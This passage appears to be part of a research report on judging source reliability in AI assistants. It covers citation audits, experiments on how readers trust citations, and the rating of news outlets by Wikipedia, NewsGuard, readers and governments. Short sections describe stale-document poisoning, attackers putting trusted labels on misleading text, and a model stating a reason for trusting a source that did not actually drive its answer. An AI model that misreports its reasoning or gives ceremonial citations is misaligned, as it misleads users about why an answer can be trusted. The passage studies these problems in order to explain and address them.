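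In Li and Chen's system, a source's accurate old articles would keep the trust scores of its false new ones high. Suppose a false March article has supporting links to ten trusted December articles from the same source and contradicts one trusted article from another source. If all links have full weight and the other scores stay at 1, its trust score is 10/11, or 0.91. If a user marks it as false, the score falls only to 0.83. Linking a source's articles only if they were published under the same owner would remove most of this effect.

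A background check might add a source's new owner but keep the old one, because Nichols and colleagues told models to add new information and never delete any. One check contained a statement that a Boston television station had no notable failed fact-checks and, later in the same check, a statement that it had distorted facts. The researchers suggest telling models to remove statements that newer evidence contradicts. Dating each statement would also help.

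A system needs the date of each claim as well as a current rating of its source. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave two models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without documents. The documents overturned 30% of one model's answers and 37% of the other's. Ranking newer documents higher reduced these rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, but only when the dates were accurate.

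### How much simulated sources can show

A simulation can show whether a method recovers the reliabilities that the researchers chose, and whether using them improves the answers. RA-RAG does well on both. But the size of the improvement depends largely on the researchers' other choices, such as how many sources are bad. With one bad source out of nine, RA-RAG did no better than giving every source an equal vote, and with seven it did 23 percentage points better. Nobody knows which case is closer to what a web search would return.

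The benefit of estimating reliability also depends on how much the sources overlap. In Lu and colleagues' main test, all six sources covered the same material, so the system could switch to the cleanest one without losing anything. When they divided the documents among the sources, which is closer to how real newspapers work, the small model's gain shrank from at least 12 percentage points to at most about 2, because the most reliable source often lacked the relevant document.

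Simulations also usually assume that the system knows who wrote each document. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a system with hand-set reliability scores and recommends a harder test in which attackers put a trusted source's label on misleading text.

Ge and colleagues' study is the closest of these to real use, because its pages and conflicts came from the web. Adding the publisher's background as text raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the comparison above. The study's ratings were coarse and its models are now old, so a better system might gain more. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect the 10- or 20-point gains found in simulations.

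## Explaining trust in a source to the user

A background check can give a language model a newspaper's owner and the date it was sold, but the person reading the model's answer usually gets only a link. The link is useful if the page contains the claim and the reader opens it. Audits of AI assistants test whether cited pages contain the claims, while surveys and experiments show how many people open the links and how citations affect those who don't.

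### How well assistants cite their sources

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written which. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Some of these answers had no links, and others linked to pages that didn't contain the claim.

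| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems | Significant factual errors, leaving out misquotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing and the fewest factual errors, so a badly sourced answer isn't necessarily wrong. Without Gemini, the rate of sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%. Gemini may look worse here than it is in everyday use, because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

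Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, objected that assistants present blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations with no sign that they differ in credibility. It also described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own some months earlier, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. There seems to have been no later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in July 2026, although the companies had updated their assistants by then. In a newer test, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. On the 22 questions it analysed,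 many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and credited sources inconsistently. A single round of questions can't detect that inconsistency. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that earlier work on citation quality hadn't measured whether an assistant cites the same sources when someone repeats a question.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools on a narrower task. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, according to Search Engine Land. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong or misleading, eWeek reports, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. Few users ask a tool to identify the source of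 an excerpt, so the result is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary answer has a bad link.

A correct link can still lead to a bad page. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 pages that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 questions. An automatic grader scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, freshness and openness about ownership. Out of a combined 100 points, GPT-5 scored 89, while ten of the 12 systems, including ordinary Google search, scored between 78 and 82. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

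Freshness had almost no correlation with the other seven qualities, so a page from an authoritative publisher was about as likely to be out of date as any other. The grader also judged freshness least accurately. On 45 pages that two people also graded, its freshness scores were off by 0.91 points on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the other qualities. The authority score rewards a long-standing reputation, which passes to the new owner when a newspaper is sold.

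For *NewsBench*, a test of AI news answers, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked senior journalists, intelligence analysts and others to define good sourcing. The resulting standard sorts each source into one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and flags media under state control. Independent experts applied the six types consistently. But a newspaper would still be classed as "journalistic" after firing its reporters, and the researchers have not yet added a deduction for sources writing outside their area of competence.

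### What citations and labels do to readers

The share of people who say they open the links in AI answers depends on which group is counted. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, according to The Decoder. Press Gazette gives a figure of 42% from the same report, among people who use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent because about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news. An earlier survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, asked about the AI answers that appear above search results, and 33% of the people who had seen them said they always or often clicked the links. All of these figures depend on people describing their own habits accurately.

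In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a chatbot roughly ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and others saw five. About half of those who saw citations got links from other people's questions, so the links had nothing to do with the answer.

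People rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, but they rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. The main test treats about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten, which makes the effect look more certain than it is. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites other studies in which additional citations did increase credibility, whether or not they supported the answer.

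The paper's abstract also claims that random citations raised trust and that trust fell when people checked them. The detailed results support these claims only weakly. Answers with random citations got lower ratings than answers with valid ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 and uncited ones 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers. People who checked gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

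Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted the answers, but not whether they trusted correct answers more than wrong ones. If a citation raises every trust rating by half a point, it doesn't help readers spot errors.

In a field experiment, Aslett and colleagues (2022) had a random group of Americans install a NewsGuard browser extension that put reliability labels beside links in search results and social media feeds. They measured reading habits and beliefs using surveys of 3,337 people and browsing records from 968 of them. After three weeks, they could not detect any average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The labels also had no appreciable effect on belief in popular falsehoods about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The heaviest readers of misinformation showed signs of switching to better sources. Most people read little misinformation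 to begin with, so the average may have had little room to improve.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied beliefs too, by having people research political issues with a chatbot or an internet search.

| Study | Duration | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | About 17 minutes | Trust was higher with citations | Five citations had no more effect than one |
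| Aslett and colleagues | Three weeks | Possibly the reading of the heaviest misinformation consumers | Average reading habits and belief in false claims |
| UK AISI | Short sessions | Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell | Chatbots and search had the same effect |

A reader who ignores the citations will find few clues in the answer about whether its sources are trustworthy. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), answers that used sources flagged as untrustworthy were no worse than others in fluency, scope or staying on topic.

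### Supporting an answer and causing it

Suppose an assistant tells the newspaper reader that the bridge will close, and cites the county's notice. The notice supports the answer if it announces the closure, and it caused the answer if the assistant would have answered differently without it. Readers tend to assume both are true, but either can be true without the other.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot wrote each answer before a program searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the valid citations had not caused the answers. Something similar may happen in commercial products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above search results for health questions. An overview's accuracy by physicians' standards was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest.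 This may be because the model relies more on its training than on the pages, or because the pages are out of date.

An answer can also come from a source it doesn't cite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through a system in which several AI agents write a research report together. In one case, an agent had several documents containing certain figures but cited only an OECD report that did not support them. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the citations a user sees as a complete record of what the system retrieved.

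This matters when a source's rating changes. If the newspaper turns out to have been unreliable since January, a developer might search the system's records for answers that cite it. The search would miss answers that depended on the newspaper but cited something else, and would include some that would have been the same without the newspaper.

A developer can find out what caused an answer by running the question again without one of the pages. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses replays with saved pages to study how a document's presentation affects which source gets the credit. But if the newspaper and the radio station both report the closure, removing either one will leave the answer unchanged, and neither will appear to have mattered. The developer also has to try removing both, and ten pages can be combined in 1,024 ways.

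A model's stated reason for trusting a source can be wrong in the same way. A model might cite a newspaper's good record as its reason for believing a claim, when it would have believed any claim that appeared twice in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, recognised better track records without using them. If such a model cited the record to explain an answer, it would describe the source accurately but misstate how it reached the answer.

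Developers can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions, such as the source's track record, and seeing whether the answer changes. Taking the explanation from the program that sets each source's weight is more dependable. RA-RAG, for instance, multiplies each source's vote by a stored number, so it can report exactly how much each source counted. This doesn't explain how a model arrived at each vote from the source's documents.

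### What a useful explanation contains

A reliability rating means little without the topic and dates it covers. The reader also needs the evidence behind the rating, to judge whether a problem with the source affects the article in question, and should be told whether an independent source supports the claim. The explanation should include what would change the assessment, so that someone who returns to the answer a year later knows what to look for.

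Here is a specimen for an invented CNET review of a wireless router, published in the middle period of the site's Wikipedia rating:

> This answer takes the router's range from a CNET review published in June 2021. As of June 2025, Wikipedia's editors rated CNET's technology articles as generally reliable up to October 2020, but couldn't agree on those from the next two years, because executives had pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. A search found no independent test of the range. A similar result from an independent laboratory would make the figure more credible, and evidence that the router's maker advertised on CNET at the time would make it less credible.

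The explanation is just under 100 words long and takes about 25 seconds to read. For an answer with five sources, explanations of this length would take two minutes, which is probably longer than the answer itself. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at the web address of a citation for only one answer in ten, and that took a single movement of the mouse. Few of them would have read the specimen. A system could show a shorter version and keep the rest behind a link:

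> CNET, June 2021. Editors disagree about its reliability in this period because of pressure to favour advertisers. No known independent test.

Even a short explanation isn't always needed. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and the source reporting it might be 90% or only 60% accurate. If no one else reports the claim, its probability is 0.69 in one case and 0.27 in the other, so the reader needs to know about the doubt. If an independent source with 90% accuracy also reports it, the figures are 0.95 and 0.77, and the reader will probably believe the claim either way. A system could therefore reserve warnings for claims that depend on a single doubtful source, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

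An explanation should distinguish the source's mistakes from the assistant's. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU study, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. A careful newspaper may therefore lose readers' trust because the assistant misquoted it.

None of the experiments above tested an explanation with all these parts. A detailed explanation might help people judge a source, or it might impress them without helping them judge it, as a ceremonial citation does. Researchers could test this by attaching explanations to both correct and incorrect answers and measuring whether trust rises for the correct ones and falls for the incorrect ones.

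### Trust that builds over months

An experiment that lasts 17 minutes mostly measures first impressions. Suppose an assistant gives a seriously flawed citation in 18% of its answers, which was the combined rate for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the EBU audit. If a user properly checks the citations in one answer out of ten, she will find a flaw about once every 56 answers. In a session of ten answers, she has a 17% chance of finding at least one. If she asks five questions a day for six months, she will find about 16, and by then she may have a very different opinion of the assistant.

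Ding and colleagues borrow from Annette Baier the idea that people who trust someone monitor them less. After weeks without finding a mistake, the user may stop opening links altogether, much as the experienced agents in Xu and colleagues' study stopped reading the documentation. She would then be less likely than in her first week to notice if one of the assistant's regular sources changed hands. People may also need more than the three weeks of labels in Aslett and colleagues' experiment to learn which labels deserve attention.

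Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning people to different kinds of explanation for several months and reducing the accuracy of one source halfway through. They could then measure how long each group kept relying on that source and how many of its errors people believed. The test could use something harmless, such as forecasts for a game in which participants bet points, because showing them false news for months would be unethical.

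## Who decides which sources are reliable

The sample explanation for the CNET review relies on a rating by Wikipedia's editors, so it will convince only readers who trust those editors. An AI system could use someone else's ratings, but a party with its own aims might capture any rater, just as it might capture a source.

| Who rates | How they decide | Evidence on accuracy | How someone could capture them |
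|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer editors | Public argument about examples | Partial agreement with other raters | Recruit, drive out or threaten editors |
| Professional raters | Journalists apply written criteria | Strong agreement among several organisations | Put pressure on their customers |
| Panels of readers | Surveys or votes | Close match with fact-checkers on 60 outlets | Create fake accounts |
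| Governments | Laws and officials' decisions | No general test | Win an election or appoint the officials |
| AI developers | Written rules and choices about training | Few published tests | Offer business deals or threaten regulation |
| The model itself | Patterns learned in training | Moderate match with experts in older models | Plant text where the model will read it |

### The dispute over Wikipedia's list

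Critics of the perennial sources list say that it excludes conservative outlets and that its editors answer to nobody. The Media Research Center, a conservative American group, makes the first complaint on its website, where Olohan (2025) calls the list an "effective blacklist of right-leaning outlets" in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*. Wales had defended the ratings as quality control.

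Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wrote its neutrality rule to admit a broad range of views. In 2025 he called on Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists and reveal who its most powerful editors are. The journalist Ashley Rindsberg has described Wikipedia's source list as the creation of a single influential editor.

The list's editors rate some right-leaning outlets as generally reliable, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Times*, and they have deprecated some left-wing sites, such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. But they have also deprecated many of the best-known pro-Trump sites. That could reflect biased editors or a real difference in accuracy, and counting outlets on each side can't show which.

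A 2024 *Nature* study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues suggests that rater bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation for lopsided source lists. Among 9,000 politically active Twitter users in 2020, conservatives shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when the researchers used quality ratings from Republicans alone. Raters trusted by conservatives might therefore also produce a lopsided list. But the study examined what people shared, so it can't show that any particular rating is right.

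Defenders of the list answer the complaint about accountability by pointing to its archives, where anyone can read the arguments behind a rating and check the examples. Many decisions also apply to a single topic, as with the Anti-Defamation League. Although readers can check an argument without knowing who made it, they can't check whether five accounts belong to one person or whether a rival publisher is paying an editor. Real names would help with that, but they would also let a government or an angry publisher identify people to threaten.

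Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, can't overrule its editors. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide" in November 2025 and proposed a more neutral approach. One editor replied that Wales was "just an editor". Someone trying to control Wikipedia's source ratings would therefore gain little by winning him over. But an outlet that considers its rating unfair can appeal only to the community that gave it.

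### How departures changed the editors' standards

In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) traced how Wikipedia's treatment of fringe views changed between 2001 and 2020. He read the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and sorted the versions from successive years into five categories. These ranged from openings that presented a fringe view as normal, without criticism, to openings that stated as fact that the view was wrong. Early versions of the article on homeopathy, for example, reported what advocates and critics each said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. None of the articles became more favourable to fringe views.

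Editors had kept the neutrality rule but come to interpret it differently. Steinsson attributes this change mainly to which editors stayed. In 2005 and 2006, Wikipedia's elected arbitrators ruled on long-running disputes over climate change and pseudoscience, and most of the editors they punished were on the side more sympathetic to fringe views. That side was then outnumbered and lost more arguments. Some of its members were banned for breaking the rules, while others left or adapted. By the time of the Daily Mail vote in 2017, many of the editors who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources were gone. Over the next four years, editors deprecated 38 more sources.

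Editors' departures can change the outcome of a vote on a source even if nobody changes their mind and the source is as accurate as before. Steinsson notes that consensus usually requires about two thirds of the votes. Suppose 60 editors want to deprecate a newspaper and 40 don't, so the proposal fails with 60%. If half of the opponents leave and everyone else votes the same way again, it passes with 75%.

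Critics can therefore cite the study as evidence that a source's rating may fall because the mix of editors has changed. Defenders can reply that on many of these subjects the editors who stayed had the better evidence, since homeopathy doesn't work and people are warming the climate. The study can't settle the argument about newspapers, partly because Steinsson grouped supporters of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism together. An editor who defends a tabloid's political reporting may have no sympathy for homeopathy. The study doesn't show how the ratings would have changed if only the believers in homeopathy had left.

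Public debate also doesn't guarantee that the more accurate side wins. Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules, but Steinsson reports that its articles lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-LGBT rhetoric.

An AI system that uses Wikipedia's ratings has to allow for changes in the editors' standards as well as in the sources. Current editors could test whether their standards have changed by rating a fixed set of old articles without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the same articles now got lower ratings, the editors would have become stricter.

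### Government pressure on raters

Professional raters use written criteria instead of open debate. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites out of 100. According to FIRE, a free-speech group that represents the company in court, the criteria include whether a site verifies its information, corrects errors and discloses its owners. NewsGuard's published method gives a site 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content. A site that failed only that test would still score 78, so the score is not the probability that a site's claims are correct.

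NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers, among others, which makes it vulnerable to pressure on its customers. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods and clients going back to 2018. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* in March 2026 that the agency was investigating whether advertising companies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold money from publishers. Another 16 organisations had similar demands outstanding, he said, so the FTC had not singled out NewsGuard.

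NewsGuard called the demand retaliation for its journalism. It pointed out that Brendan Carr, who now chairs the US communications regulator, had accused it in 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". It also said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson replied that every investigation imposes costs and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. But an investigation that expensive could ruin a smaller rater before a court ruled.

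NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the company also challenged a condition the FTC put on the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In April three more groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, accepted similar terms. UPI notes that they did not admit wrongdoing. These companies may not direct an advertiser's money according to a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC has since announced a similar proposed order with a fourth agency, Havas.

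The day after the April settlement, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. A judge then refused to block the merger condition, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

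The same court, the D.C. Circuit, had ruled against the FTC in a related case a year earlier. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission, et al* (2025), it refused to let the agency enforce a demand against Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, while an appeal continued.

The FTC's concern about shared lists is reasonable, since one mistaken rating could make an honest publisher lose most of its advertising. But its orders go further than preventing collusion, because they also restrict an agency that decides on its own to avoid publishers with poor standards.

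Wikipedia carries no advertising, so politicians have put pressure on its volunteers and on the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it. In August 2025 two senior House Republicans began investigating organised manipulation of articles (House Oversight Committee, *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia*, 2025). In their letter (House Oversight Committee, 2025), they cite research on the Pravda network and ask about editors whom Wikipedia had caught breaking its rules.

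The concern about manipulation is reasonable, because editors have cited the network's sites. But White, who spent six years on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, objects to the demand for that committee's private communications. She says such threats make the volunteers' work much harder even if nothing comes of them. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz also wrote to the foundation about ideological bias, including in the source list. The editors still control the ratings, and in early 2026 they deprecated Grokipedia.

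Governments could also rate sources, but they would then be judging outlets that report on them, and each election could put a new party in charge of the ratings. They may be more useful if they supply evidence and leave the ratings to others. The European Media Freedom Act, for example, requires news outlets to disclose their owners. A public record of ownership would help every rater notice when an outlet is sold.

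### When raters agree

In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated strongly. They then combined the sets into ratings for 11,520 sites.

Ordinary readers can produce ratings similar to those of professional fact-checkers. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two surveys in which almost 2,000 Americans said how much they trusted 60 outlets. Some were mainstream, some were extremely partisan and some published invented stories. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them far more than the other two kinds. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings.

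A high correlation can come almost entirely from easy cases. Suppose a third of outlets are good and score 1, and the rest are bad and score 0. Two raters can both tell the groups apart, but within each group their scores vary at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their correlation is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance:

0.222 / (0.222 + 0.040) ≈ 0.85.

These two raters agree closely overall, but neither can tell a good newspaper from a slightly worse one. This makes it hard for them to judge a newspaper that has declined since it was sold.

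Another weakness of readers' ratings is that they depend partly on familiarity. When Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know an outlet, the panel became much worse at recognising bad sources, because most of the bad sites were obscure and unfamiliarity had been a useful warning. But unfamiliarity would also count against a good local newspaper that few readers know, and it wouldn't warn them about a familiar newspaper that had been captured.

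Raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters classify sources as reliable or unreliable, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the sources. Now suppose both judge an outlet only by whether it publishes corrections, which gives the right verdict 70% of the time. They will agree on every source, although each is less accurate than before. Real raters share some of their evidence, such as published fact-checks and one another's ratings. Agreement would be better evidence of accuracy if someone also checked a random sample of claims from the rated outlets.

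### Requiring agreement across political divides

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a more demanding kind of agreement. Volunteers write notes correcting posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic model predicts each person's rating of a note as

rating = μ + g + h + (p × q),

where μ is the overall average, g is how generous the rater is, and h is how helpful the note is across groups. The rater's political position is p and the note's is q, so the last term accounts for people favouring notes from their own side. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings and uses h to decide which notes to show.

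The same method could rate newspapers. Suppose every reader has a position of +1 or −1, all readers are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. Readers at +1 rate newspaper A 0.9 and readers at −1 rate it 0.1, while both groups rate newspaper B 0.7. This gives A an h of 0 and a q of 0.4, and B an h of 0.2 and a q of 0. If 80% of readers are at +1, a simple average puts A ahead, by 0.74 to 0.70, but the method still ranks B higher.

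A newspaper therefore couldn't raise its rating just by recruiting supporters from one side. Someone more patient could create accounts that vote with the other side for months before backing the newspaper. The method also gives each side a near-veto. If one party's supporters refuse to believe accurate statements about vaccines, a source that publishes those statements will get a low rating.

Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 97% of a sample of public notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. This is good evidence that the notes people saw were mostly accurate, but the study didn't measure how many accurate notes one side had kept from appearing.

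### What developers tell their models about sources

AI developers influence which sources their models believe through both written rules and training. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives text from web pages, files and tools no authority by default. Under this rule, a model shouldn't obey instructions in a web page, but the rule doesn't cover whether to believe the page's claims. The Model Spec says answers to factual questions should be grounded in reliable sources. On disputed subjects, it says the model should describe the significant views and how much support each has.

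Anthropic's constitution also treats instructions in a document as information, and it advises models to be sceptical of low-quality websites. It says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts, and it rejects false balance where the evidence is clear. A model following it could reject the CDC's new text on vaccines. But neither company's document lists reliable publishers or gives a procedure for noticing when a publisher's reliability has changed, so the model has to rely largely on its own judgement.

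AI models judged the reliability of news outlets only moderately well in an audit that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer published in 2025. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with experts' ratings. All nine leaned towards liberal outlets, and telling a model to adopt a partisan identity shifted its ratings towards that side. Newer models may do better, but when two models agree about a source, the second may still add little evidence, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

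Developers also have business interests in the ratings. If OpenAI rated news publishers, it would be judging both companies it pays to use their articles, such as News Corp, and *The New York Times*, which sued it in 2023. A developer may also want to please a government. In July 2025 an executive order told US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials could decide that a model isn't neutral because it gives a partisan outlet a low rating, even if there are good reasons for the rating.

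### One rating, several ratings or the user's choice

When organisations share a rating, they get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. If five organisations each check 40 claims from a newspaper that is right 90% of the time, each estimate will have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If they pool all 200 checks, the error falls to about 2 points. A publisher that disputes its rating also has only one organisation to persuade. But anyone who gains control of the rater can influence every system that uses its ratings.

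If there are several raters and one is corrupted, its ratings will disagree with the others. Suppose five raters all correctly estimate that a newspaper is right 60% of the time, and its owner then bribes one of them to say 95%. The mean rises to 67%, but the median stays at 60% until the owner has bribed three. This protection fails if the raters copy one another. Competition among raters can also lower standards when the companies being rated choose and pay them, as issuers of mortgage bonds did before the 2008 financial crisis.

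Raters could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by sharing a record of the claims they have checked but calculating their ratings separately. Others could then recalculate any rating from the same record, which would make a dishonest one easier to expose. The record would need protection, since someone who wanted to control the ratings could try to add false checks to it.

Letting users choose their rater would help people who distrust Wikipedia's editors or NewsGuard. It could also help communities whose newspapers the main raters have never checked, and so reduce the credibility injustice that Miranda Fricker described. But a newspaper's accuracy doesn't depend on who is reading it. A user who chooses a rater because it gives her favourite newspaper a high rating may trust that newspaper too much.

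Other settings depend on the user, such as how sure she needs to be before acting and which mistakes would harm her most. It seems reasonable to let her choose those freely. If she also chooses a rater, the system could alert her when most other raters disagree with that rater about a source that matters to her answer.

### When one model serves very many people

Small errors in a rating can have large effects if one model answers most people's questions. Suppose two newspapers cover the same county, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 88%. A system that checks 225 random claims from each will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. If a thousand systems each made their own checks, about 250 would prefer the less accurate newspaper, and both newspapers would keep some readers. If everyone used one model that always cited the higher-rated newspaper, the more accurate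 one would have about a one-in-four chance of getting no citations.

Anthropic's constitution notes that all copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

Publishers may already be losing visits to AI answers. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. Some of the difference between pages with and without summaries may arise because summaries appear for different kinds of questions, but a newspaper that depends on search traffic has reason to worry.

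A low rating could also be self-fulfilling. If it drives readers away from a newspaper, the newspaper may have to lay off reporters, and its accuracy may then fall to the level the model had wrongly assigned it. If the model has stopped reading the newspaper, the original mistake will go undetected. This sequence is still conjecture, but Song and colleagues' experiments show that models pass over better results from websites they tend to avoid.

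A developer could reduce the risk by dividing citations among sources that its evidence can't tell apart in reliability. In the example, the two newspapers differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Citing each newspaper half the time would lower the average accuracy of the cited reports only from 90% to 89%. Readers would still see both newspapers, and the developer would keep learning about both. Publishing each estimate with its date and reasons would also let a newspaper dispute a mistake while it still had reporters.
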